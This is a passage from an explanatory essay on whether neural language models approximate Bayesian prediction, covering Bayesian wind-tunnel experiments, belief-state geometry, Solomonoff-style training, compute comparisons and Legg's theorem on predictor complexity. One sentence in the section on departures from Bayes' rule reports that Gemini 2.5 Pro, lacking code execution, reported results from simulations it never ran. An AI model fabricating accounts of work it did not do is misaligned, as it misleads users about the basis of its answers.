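The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the network. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits that q loses compared with p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. If the training sequences come from several sources, p(y | c) is the sum over all sources of

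(posterior probability of the source after c) × (probability that this source gives y),

which is the posterior predictive. Each source's prior is its share of the training data.

An exact Bayesian program calculates the posterior afresh for every sequence. In amortised inference, most of the computation happens during training, and the trained network then produces an approximate answer in one pass through its layers. This also explains in-context learning, in which a network's predictions improve as it reads more of a sequence although its parameters stay fixed. The network in the example would predict heads with probability 0.5 at first, 0.68 after one head and 0.76 after two, because each toss is evidence about the coin.

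*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this view and calls the network's remaining error the amortisation gap. The gap can arise because the network is too small to represent the exact answer, it was trained on too little data, or training stopped at an imperfect solution. The theory covers only sequences like those in training. On other sequences, the network's predictions can differ from the Bayesian answer by any amount.

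### Bayesian wind tunnels

Nobody can measure the amortisation gap on English, because nobody knows the exact posterior. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) therefore built artificial tasks, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels. These tasks have known exact posteriors and far too many variations for a model to memorise.

In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner, and the sequence reveals the pairs one at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes. After 16 pairs, four partners are left, so each should get a probability of 1/4 for the next new symbol. In another task, a hidden Markov model with five states produces the sequence. The model's probabilities are new for each sequence and are encoded at its start, and the forward algorithm gives the exact answer. In a third task, the network sees 16 pairs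 of symbols and must then give the partners of three of the symbols, which tests whether it can look up an earlier item by its content.

For the first two tasks, Agarwal and colleagues compared the entropy of the network's prediction, which is the average loss implied by its own probabilities, with the entropy of the exact answer. On the code task, the exact answer's entropy averages about 3.2 bits.

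| Network | Secret code, error in bits | Hidden Markov model, error in bits | Looking up pairs, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

The networks had similar numbers of parameters, between about 2.7 and 4.8 million on the first two tasks. The LSTM solved the code task, which requires only a running list of the partners already used. It failed when it had to update probabilities for a changing state or find an arbitrary earlier pair. The plain network received the whole sequence at once but had neither attention nor memory, and it failed on every task. Agarwal and colleagues caution that these results come from one training procedure and that better training might narrow the gaps.

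Two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ, so the researchers also compared the full predictions on the code task. The predictions diverged from the exact Bayesian ones by less than 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits).

With settings tuned for each task, the transformer's error fell to 0.003 bits on the code and 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov model. The error on the hidden Markov model is about 650 times smaller than the one in the table, for a network of almost the same size. How closely a transformer matches the Bayesian answer evidently depends a great deal on how it is set up and trained. The tuned network had trained on sequences of 20 symbols, and its error grew gradually on longer ones, to 0.013 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 at 50, whereas a network that had merely memorised a procedure for 20 steps would probably have failed abruptly.

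The code network's internal calculations also resembled eliminating hypotheses. A transformer's attention compares a vector for the current position, the query, with a vector for each earlier position, the key, and draws information from the positions that match. In the first layer, the keys of different symbols pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which kept the symbols separate. In deeper layers, attention narrowed to the possibilities the evidence had not ruled out. The last layers arranged their outputs along a curve in order of how uncertain the correct answer was.

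Agarwal and colleagues removed these parts to test whether they mattered. Removing any single layer increased the error more than tenfold. For the hidden Markov task, they trained a version without attention in the top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols but 1.79 bits at 50, so attention in those layers seems essential for updating beliefs over longer sequences.

### The geometry of belief states

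Researchers at Simplex, an organisation that studies what neural networks represent internally, had predicted the shape such beliefs should take. For a hidden Markov model with three states, any set of beliefs about the current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all three. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule.

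Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, chose a model with three hidden states that generates strings of the letters A, B and C. An observer's possible beliefs about the current state, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer on the strings alone, then used linear regression to look for the belief points in the 64 numbers output by the network's last layer. The fractal appeared, and it became sharper as training progressed. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, which shows that the fractal came from the network's activations and not from the fitting.

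A second experiment tested whether the network keeps information that doesn't help predict the next symbol. The source produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Distances between beliefs in the network's activations closely followed distances between the exact Bayesian beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They followed differences between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues found this pattern only when they combined activations from all layers, since the last layer can discard information that isn't needed for the next prediction.

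In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to real language. A language model generated the text while a program shifted the model's activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the program switched to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of this text. The current direction could be identified from the transformer's activations 57.7% of the time. An exact Bayesian observer who knew how the text was made could identify it 76.2% of the time, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

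The fit to the exact beliefs was only moderate (R² = 0.49). A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached 0.41 on the same test. Most of the fit therefore came from identifying the current direction from recent words, and only a small part from having learned which direction was likely to come next.

### Networks trained on the output of random programs

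The training data determine the prior, so researchers can choose data to match the Bayesian method they want a network to imitate. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated strings of zeros and ones from random context trees, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. After training on strings of 256 symbols, their largest transformer matched the loss of context tree weighting, and their largest LSTM came close. On strings of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs got only moderately worse.

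Bondaschi (2026), in *Universal Prediction in the Age of Large Language Models*, found that single-layer transformers struggle to learn one fixed Markov source, and traced the problem to how their parameters are initialized and shared between input and output.

Grau-Moya and colleagues then aimed for the Solomonoff predictor, which averages over every computer program. If each bit of a program is chosen by tossing a fair coin, a given program of ℓ bits appears with probability 2^−ℓ, which is exactly Solomonoff's prior. Training a network on the output of such programs therefore pushes it towards his predictor. In practice, the researchers stopped each program after 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They also favoured programs likely to do something interesting, which raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. They proved that, in the ideal case, the predictor remains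 universal after this kind of change.

No exact answer exists for comparison here, so Grau-Moya and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the Solomonoff predictor's loss from the lengths of the programs, after removing redundant instructions. All the networks had a loss below this rather loose limit, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. Some of what the transformers learned also slightly improved their accuracy on separate tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are as general as the Solomonoff predictor.

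### Wyeth's test of GPT-2

In June 2025 Cole Wyeth asked the reverse question, whether a model trained only on ordinary text can predict the output of random programs. Several papers, including one Wyeth co-wrote, had described in-context learning as an approximation to the Solomonoff predictor, but he knew of no convincing experimental evidence. If language models did badly on this test, that description would be hard to defend.

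Wyeth used code from Grau-Moya's team to generate 10,000 sequences of zeros and ones, and gave them as comma-separated digits to GPT-2 models of several sizes, with no extra training. Wyeth counted only the probabilities the models gave to 0 and 1, rescaled to add up to one. For comparison, Wyeth prepared context tree weighting models using 10,000 other sequences, and a transformer trained specifically on program outputs.

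The specialised transformer had the lowest total loss by a small margin. Every GPT-2 model easily beat context tree weighting, and giving the context trees a longer context helped little. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, although they seemed slightly better on long sequences.

Wyeth described this as a one-week project with a somewhat rushed analysis. The specialised transformer had only 52,000 training steps, versus 500,000 in the original work, so its score probably understates what such a network can do. The sequences also varied in length, which makes some of the averages misleading. Wyeth concluded that it was still unclear whether language models approximate the Solomonoff predictor or do something else that happens to work on this data.

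That doubt is reasonable because context tree weighting is the best predictor for sequences from context trees, but a program can count, copy or run a loop, which a context tree can't represent well. Any method that finds a wider range of patterns should therefore beat it here, whether or not it weighs them as Bayes' rule requires. The test does show that a network can learn such a method from English text alone, without anyone choosing the hypotheses.

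### Where language models depart from Bayes' rule

The strongest evidence against the Bayesian account comes from a consistency test. In the coin example, the exact prediction after one head is 0.68. Suppose the predictor simulates the next toss before predicting the one after it. It gets a head with probability 0.68, which raises its prediction to 0.765, and a tail with probability 0.32, which lowers it to 0.5. The average prediction, 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5, is still 0.68. A simulated toss contains no new evidence, so it should not change the prediction on average. Every Bayesian predictor has this martingale property when the order of the data doesn't matter.

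*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on artificial data of this kind. The models passed in some settings when they generated only a few imaginary data points, but their predictions drifted over longer runs. Their uncertainty also did not shrink as it should when they received more real data. Falck and colleagues concluded that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

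Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate the exact rules and measure how many extra bits the violations add. After 256 coin tosses, Qwen 2.5's loss was higher than that of the exact Bayesian answer by 0.020 bits per toss for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.011 for the 14-billion version. With four possible symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022. These gaps are small, but the extra bits may keep accumulating. At 0.011 bits per toss, they would total 11 bits over a thousand tosses, while the KT estimator never uses more than about 6 extra bits to learn a coin's bias over the same number of tosses.

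After 256 tosses, the Bayesian prediction is also almost the same as the plain frequency of heads, so a good match there is little evidence that the model follows Bayes' rule. Chlon and colleagues therefore made the comparison with fewer examples too, and there Qwen's predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the plain frequencies. On a harder task, predicting the next number from two others, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss was still 0.318 bits higher than that of the exact answer after 100 examples.

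*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates are approximately Bayesian but deteriorate as a game goes on.

Newer models can also work through the calculation step by step before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a prior over eight fictional classes of protein, the probabilities of different experimental results, and then the results. When the models answered without reasoning, they gave the correct class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program did. The best open model, Gemma 4, matched the program when it reasoned first.

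In a harder version, no formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified this, but when it couldn't run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a simulation and came close to the exact posterior. The accurate answer came from an explicitly Bayesian program that a person could read and check, whereas in the wind tunnels the network produced the answer directly from its learned parameters.

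### From coin tosses to English

All these exact comparisons use problems whose hypotheses researchers can list. English has no agreed list of hidden states, and the derivation at the start of this section doesn't supply one. It proves that the best predictor gives each word its true probability in context. These probabilities can be described as a Bayesian average over the sources of the training text, but that description doesn't identify the sources or show how close a given network comes to the average.

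In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for signs of the same mechanisms in several families of larger models, including Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral. In the last layer of each model, they found a direction that corresponded to the model's uncertainty about the next token. But removing this direction from a small Pythia model did not proportionately harm its Bayesian-like behaviour, so the model probably doesn't depend on it alone. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that language models calculate true posteriors for natural text.

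*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches a large model for the triangles and higher-dimensional shapes that beliefs should form, and reports only preliminary results. One difficulty is that a group of features can fill out a triangle without representing beliefs, because each feature covers a different part of the same variable's range.

The small experiments therefore show that transformers can learn Bayesian updating from log loss alone, but not how much of a large model's skill with English comes from it. The departures from Bayes' rule don't show this either, since a model can make inconsistent predictions about coin tosses and still predict text better than any known glass-box method.

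### What a glass-box rival can still offer

If a network already comes close to the Bayesian answer for some set of hypotheses, a glass-box method with the same hypotheses can predict better only by closing the remaining difference, the amortisation gap. On the 256-symbol strings from context trees, that gap was almost zero. A glass-box method with better hypotheses could gain more, as Yang and Piantadosi's program learner did on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, but the gain would come from the hypotheses and not from Bayes' rule. Otherwise, its advantage would have to be in readability, guarantees or cost.

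Context tree weighting has clearly stronger guarantees than the transformer. Its loss bound holds for every string, regardless of length, while the transformer that matched it on 256 symbols failed on 1,024. Explicit Bayesian methods can also require far less computation. For a hidden Markov model with five states, the forward algorithm evaluates 25 transitions per symbol. The transformer that imitated it was trained for 100,000 steps and uses nearly all of its 2.68 million parameters for each symbol.

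Both advantages depend on someone having written down suitable hypotheses first, and reading a network's beliefs currently does too. Shai and colleagues could find the fractal because they had built the source and knew its three states. With the forward algorithm, anyone can read the same beliefs directly from its running totals.

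## The gaps in data and computation, and their causes

The forward algorithm takes little computation with five hidden states, but a model of English needs far more states. The table compares a large published example of each kind of model. Asterisks mark estimates.

| Method | Example | Training text | Training operations | Operations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitman–Yor | Teh's 4-gram model | 15 million words | 2 × 10^11 * | 50 per seating plan * |
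| Context tree weighting | CTW 0.1 on enwik9 | 1 billion bytes | 4 × 10^12 * | 4,000 per byte * |
| Suffix array | Infini-gram | 5 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^14 comparisons * | Several hundred look-ups * |
| Program search | Yang and Piantadosi's English-like grammar | 3,000 symbols * | 5 × 10^16 * | Unknown |
| Hidden Markov model | Monarch model, 524,288 states | 90 million characters | 4 × 10^17 per pass * | 1.5 billion per character * |
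| Transformer | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 810 billion * |

The transformer's figures follow from a rule of thumb. To predict a token, a transformer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Training must also work out how a change in each parameter would affect the loss, which takes about four more operations. Llama 3.1 therefore needed about

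6 × (405 × 10^9 parameters) × (15.6 × 10^12 tokens) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

which matches the total that Meta gives.

The other estimates are rougher. The Pitman–Yor figure assumes 50 operations per word and 300 sampling passes, and the context tree figure assumes contexts of 48 bits with ten operations per bit. The program learner's total assumes that each of its 90 threads performed a billion operations a second for seven days, on 300 sentences of ten symbols. Any of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, but Llama 3.1 used about 10^14 times as many operations as the Pitman–Yor model and a million times as much text.

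Some glass-box methods use a lot of computation for what they learn. The program learner used about seven times as many operations per symbol as Llama 3.1 used per token. The hidden Markov model (HMM) needs as much arithmetic to score one character as a transformer with about 760 million parameters needs for one token.

### Do some models learn less from each word?

One possible cause is statistical. Researchers often describe how a model's loss falls with the number of training tokens N by a formula such as

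loss = E + A / N^b.

E is the loss the model would approach with unlimited text, and b sets how fast the loss falls toward E as text is added. Halving the excess over E takes about 10 times as much text if b is 0.3, and 1,024 times as much if b is 0.1. A family of models could fall behind because its E is too high or its b is too low, and more money or hardware would not fix either.

To test this, researchers would train each family on increasing amounts of the same text, with enough computation that only the amount of text limits the result. The existing evidence on counting models comes close to such a test. Infini-gram gained only about two percentage points of accuracy on web text each time its corpus doubled, and the length of exact matches grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size. A Pitman–Yor model weighs its counts better, but it depends on the same matches. HMMs have a different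 statistical problem, because a single hidden state can carry little information about earlier text.

Neural networks also beat counting models on the small Penn Treebank, so large corpora don't explain their whole lead. But these results cover only particular families of models. A Bayesian model that shared evidence between similar words might scale much better, and nobody has measured one on billions of words.

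### Which calculations suit the chips

Another possible cause is that Bayesian methods make poor use of modern hardware. An H100, a chip widely used to train language models, can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers but read only about 1.7 × 10^12 such numbers a second from its main memory. To run the chip at full speed, a program has to use each number it reads about 600 times. Transformers can do this because they apply the same parameters to thousands of tokens at once. Gradient descent also lets many chips work on different texts and then combine their results.

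Context tree weighting reads a few counts from scattered places in memory and uses each for perhaps ten operations, which would use less than 2% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. It must also update those counts before predicting the next bit. Teh's sampler is also sequential, because it reseats one customer at a time based on where everyone else is sitting. If two processors reseat customers in the same restaurant at once, they will work from outdated counts. Approximate methods can tolerate some outdated counts.

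The limited memory of HMMs explains their worse predictions better than hardware does. The forward algorithm consists of multiplications that these chips do well, and a program can run it on many texts at once. Yet even after HMMs became much larger, they still predicted worse than neural networks. Hardware is a more convincing explanation for the gap in program search. Each candidate program runs different instructions, while the chips are fastest when they apply the same instruction to many numbers. Adding threads allows more searches at once but doesn't speed up any single search.

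### Money and people

The third explanation, that neural networks received far more investment, probably doesn't account for how they first got ahead, because they overtook counting models that had started out better funded. Neural networks certainly receive more investment now. But in 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google built n-gram models from up to 2 trillion tokens, as much text as Llama 2 used sixteen years later. At about that time, Mnih and Hinton were testing their neural models on 14 million words.

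Explicitly Bayesian models never had the kind of support that large language models have had. Google's largest n-gram models used a crude smoothing rule whose scores don't add up to one, because it took little computation. The Sequence Memoizer's tests used little text, and the context tree entry in Mahoney's benchmark used little memory. Small teams have found large improvements. For example, Monarch matrices alone reduced the loss of hidden Markov models by about 0.75 bits per token on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which suggests that easy gains may remain.

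Nobody has given equally skilled teams the same budget to improve each method, which would be the cleanest test of what causes the gaps. The existing evidence suggests that the causes differ between models. Counting models and HMMs have statistical limits that more money can't remove. Nobody has built the richer Bayesian models, such as those that search for programs, at a large enough scale to find their limits, because the search is so slow. More investment might have produced faster searches, but there is little evidence of how much faster.

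### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Two well-known essays interpret this kind of history in opposite ways. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods able to use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' knowledge of a problem, in fields including chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He says that building in such knowledge brings quick gains, but these level off, and the effort distracts researchers from methods that would keep improving as computers get cheaper.

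In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. One of Hooker's main examples is neural networks, which lost out for decades. Researchers had the essential training algorithm by the 1980s, but deep networks became dominant only after 2012, when researchers trained them on graphics chips designed for video games. Hooker worries that as chips become more specialised for neural networks, it will be harder for other ideas to compete.

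Sutton would count the hand-written grammars and carefully chosen priors of Bayesian language models as the kind of built-in knowledge that loses to general methods. But his lesson isn't evidence against Bayes' rule itself. In his account of speech recognition, hidden Markov models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in the 1970s. The Solomonoff predictor has almost no built-in assumptions about its subject, and Yang and Piantadosi's learner relies on search, one of the two general methods Sutton recommends.

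If Hooker is right, different machines would produce different winners. The compression contests partly support this, because their limits on time and hardware affect which kind of program wins. But those limits don't make a counting program predict as well as a transformer that is given a week to run, and the HMM results show that suitable hardware isn't enough. Hooker's argument is strongest for methods that nobody has yet been able to run at scale.

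### Does the Bayesian ideal lead to an algorithm?

The machine learning researcher Jacob Buckman objects, more fundamentally, that Bayesian ideals do not yield practical algorithms. Bayes' rule specifies how to use the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, but not how to get that probability.

Suppose "muddy" and "wet" are each four times as likely in a passage about a river as in one about a financial firm. If the two words occur independently within each kind of passage, seeing both favours the river by 16 to 1. If they nearly always occur together, the second word adds almost no evidence, and the correct ratio is close to 4 to 1. A modeller therefore has to specify how clues like these depend on each other, and 30 yes-or-no clues have more than a billion combinations. A neural network can learn useful combinations from examples without anyone listing them.

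*Against strong bayesianism* takes the objection further, accepting Bayesian statistics as a tool but rejecting the idea that it defines an ideal of reasoning for real minds and machines to approximate. It compares the ideal to a gigantic lookup table that stores the best action for every situation. Such a table would behave perfectly, but studying it would reveal nothing about how to think. Similarly, the Solomonoff predictor has to simulate every possible universe, which is different from reasoning with limited time.

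One reply is that treating clues as independent is only the simplest Bayesian model. A modeller can put a prior on a flexible regression, or on a neural network, and use the data to learn how the clues interact. Neural networks also depend on arbitrary choices, such as the number of layers and the training settings. Another reply is that an ideal can be useful without being an algorithm. A commenter on the essay compares the Bayesian ideal to the Carnot engine, whose efficiency is the theoretical limit for heat engines. Engineers can use its equations even though the equations alone don't make an engine more efficient.

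Another commenter describes such a use in a large company's spelling and grammar checker. Its code multiplied a prior by evidence for and against each correction, though nobody there still knew this. Over the years, engineers had given the two kinds of evidence different exponents because this seemed to fit the data better. The commenter saw no Bayesian reason for the difference, investigated, and found that some of the test data had leaked into the training data. Fixing the leak improved the checker.

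Buckman's objection is too strong as a general rule, because context tree weighting calculates an exact Bayesian average in time proportional to the length of the text. The objection is more accurate for English, because the Bayesian models that run quickly have hypotheses too simple for the language, and the richer ones have no fast algorithm. Theory has also tended to follow practice. For example, Teh derived Kneser–Ney smoothing from a prior eleven years after Kneser and Ney published it.

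### How fast neural networks are improving

Any rival would also have to catch up with language models that keep improving. These figures from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The losses use natural logarithms, and all the models predicted the same held-out code.

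| Model | Log loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Most of the improvement is recent. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from training after the prediction stage. Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, date the acceleration to February 2026. The size of the acceleration is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times the earlier rate.

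The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The held-out code set is small, and recent models train more heavily on code, which could exaggerate their progress. Two other sets of measurements make this less likely. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested the base models of 19 openly available systems on code, web text and other material, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated. Anthropic's curve, which uses different data and units, has a similar shape. Its loss stayed at 0.279 for three models between June 2024 and February 2025, but had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026 and then fell to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. An unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November.

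Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published that curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than 2.7 times the total for Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. It excludes the experiments that lead to better algorithms, which also take a great deal of computation.

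### Could the same progress help Bayesian methods?

If algorithms matter this much, a less popular method might catch up through better ideas, without a larger budget. That depends on whether the improvements also work for other kinds of model. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates the effects of better text and better model designs by training small transformers with every combination of yearly designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the computation needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent.

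Cleaner and more varied text should help any model trained on it. Counting models may be especially sensitive to the choice of text, as infini-gram's results on BabyLM suggest. But Patel and Han trained only transformers and scored them mainly on multiple-choice questions, so their 12-fold gain is only a rough guide to what a Bayesian model would gain. Developers also select text by testing what improves neural networks, and the same text may not suit a table of counts or a grammar.

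The improvements in model design are harder to transfer to Bayesian methods. Many of them concern attention, the scaling of numbers between layers, or the steps of gradient descent. An HMM whose probabilities come from a neural network could use some of these, but a program that samples seating plans has no layers or gradients. Patel and Han also argue that the 3.7-fold figure understates what model research achieved, because the main contribution of that research was to make much larger training runs possible. Bayesian methods need the same kind of progress, but it would have to come from their own advances, such as samplers that work across thousands of chips.

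Small experiments may also give the wrong impression of a new idea. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that grow with the size of the training run. In an invented example, one design saves only 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. The benefits of a Bayesian method could also grow with scale, and an experiment on 15 million words would not reveal this. Or the method could get worse with scale, like the program learner, which works well on tiny languages but slows down drastically on larger ones.

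### Scarce text and ample computation

Computing power grows faster than the supply of human-written text, so neural network researchers have begun to study what to do when text is the scarce resource. These conditions should favour Bayesian methods, because they work well with small samples and their slow inference matters less when computation is plentiful.

The simplest approach is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, but that the benefit then shrinks rapidly. An exact Bayesian model gains nothing from a second pass because it has already learned everything from the text that its prior allows. Counting the same words twice would only make it overconfident. It would have to use the extra computation to consider a larger set of hypotheses or search more thoroughly.

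In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 200 million tokens with no limit on computation. More passes and more parameters eventually made the predictions worse because the networks began to memorise the text. Two changes helped a great deal, and both have Bayesian interpretations.

The first was to make weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training, 30 times stronger than usual. In the simplest case this is equivalent to a prior. If each parameter w has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation s, the most probable parameters are those that minimise

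total loss on the training text + Σ w² / (2s²).

Making the penalty 30 times stronger corresponds to dividing s by √30, or about 5.5. The equivalence is only approximate for the training methods used on large networks, and training still produces a single set of parameters instead of averaging over the alternatives.

The other change, called ensembling, was to train several networks separately and average their predictions. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and two networks give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct one. Their odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Averaging the networks' raw scores gives the geometric mean of these odds, which is 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. The loss is then 0.42 bits, while the two networks' separate losses average 0.58 bits. The combined loss never exceeds the average of the separate losses, and it is lower when the networks make different errors.

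Kim and colleagues combined all their changes and matched their baseline's loss with 5.17 times less text. They also trained one network, an eighth of the ensemble's size, to imitate the ensemble, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that an ensemble's excess loss, compared with an unlimited ensemble, is inversely proportional to the number of networks, so two networks provide half of the possible gain over a single network and eight provide seven eighths. Adding rephrased versions of the training text lowered the unlimited ensemble's loss by at least 0.12.

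An ensemble resembles a Bayesian mixture, but it usually weights its networks equally, whereas Bayes' rule would weight each by its prior and by how well it had predicted the training text. With millions of tokens, Bayes' rule would usually give nearly all the weight to one network, losing the benefit of averaging. *q0* (2026) reduces the computation needed by saving several versions of a network during a single training run, and it learns how much weight to give each one, but like the other systems it remains a black box.

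Neural networks have thus gained some of the advantages of Bayesian methods in the setting that should suit those methods best. The same setting could be used to test the statistical explanation, which has not yet been done. Two hundred million tokens is about thirteen times as much text as Teh used, so a Pitman–Yor model trained on that much would fit easily on a present-day computer. If it and a large HMM were given as much computation as they could use and still predicted text clearly worse than the ensemble, neither hardware nor the amount of computation they need could explain the gap.

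## Whether a model large enough to compete stays readable

A Bayesian method that caught up with large neural networks would have absorbed about as much information about language as they have, and people might find that information just as hard to read. Wyeth (2025) expects this loss of readability in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay Wyeth describes as intuitive speculation. It discusses the hope that a short, carefully commented program could be both intelligent and safe. Wyeth thinks a fairly short program for intelligence is possible, but expects that it would learn and modify itself until its contents looked like noise.

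A commenter on the essay makes a similar point using the fact that tires are usually black. If programmers write this and countless other facts into the source code, the code becomes enormous and hard to follow. If they leave these facts out, the program has to learn them. The learning program may be short and clear, but the program that trained GPT-3 was too, and it still produced a model that is hard to read.

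One of Wyeth's reasons comes from compression. A file that no program can shorten looks random, because a better compressor could use any regularity to shorten it. If understanding is a kind of compression, deep knowledge compressed as far as possible would look like noise from outside. But nobody has to store a model in its shortest form. Programmers keep source code in a readable form that is much longer than its compressed version, and a model's designer could likewise use extra bits to keep the model readable.

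### Legg's theorem

Wyeth also relies on a theorem by Shane Legg. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether a short program could learn to predict a very wide range of sequences. His predictors read the bits of a sequence so far and guess the next one, and a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

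The theorem states that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then

K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that depends on neither p nor n. A predictor that can learn everything up to a high complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

The proof constructs an infinite sequence that p never learns. At each step, it runs p on the bits so far and adds the opposite of p's guess, so every guess is wrong. For example, if p guesses 0 first and then always repeats the previous bit, the sequence is 101010….

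A program can generate the defeating sequence by running p and flipping each guess. Flipping takes only a few fixed instructions, so the sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n. Therefore n < K(p) + c, which is the theorem.

Probabilistic predictors have the same problem. A program could run context tree weighting and always output whichever bit had the lower probability. That probability is never above one half, so context tree weighting would need at least one bit per symbol however long the sequence ran, no better than storing the sequence directly. Yet the program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than context tree weighting itself.

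Legg also shows that the limit is nearly exact. A predictor of about 1,021 bits plus a constant is enough for all sequences with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits. It stores how many of the programs of up to 1,000 bits generate endless sequences. To predict the next symbol, it runs all the programs of up to 1,000 bits until that many have produced output reaching that symbol, then uses the output of one that matches the sequence so far.

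A further theorem shows that, above some complexity, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity. Legg estimates this threshold at around 1,000 bits. The theorem doesn't rule out the guarantee for context tree weighting, because that guarantee compares the method only with context trees.

### What the theorem implies for language

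The theorem applies only indirectly to language. It concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences constructed to make them fail, and English was not constructed for that purpose. A simple predictor can also learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will eventually predict correctly on any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complex its beginning.

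Legg also proves that sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor can learn any sequence for which some program writes the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and follows the first one whose output matches. After 100 bits, each prediction takes about 6 × 10^60 steps. Legg notes that versions of his theorem hold for measures of complexity that include computing time. In practice, then, a predictor with very broad abilities has to be either long, as large language models are, or slow.

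Wyeth points out that the complexity can come from the training data rather than the initial program. The procedure for training a transformer is fairly simple, and the model doesn't need to predict well at the start, because people use it only after training has filled its parameters with information from the text. A short Bayesian program could grow into a powerful predictor in the same way, but the result would no longer be short.

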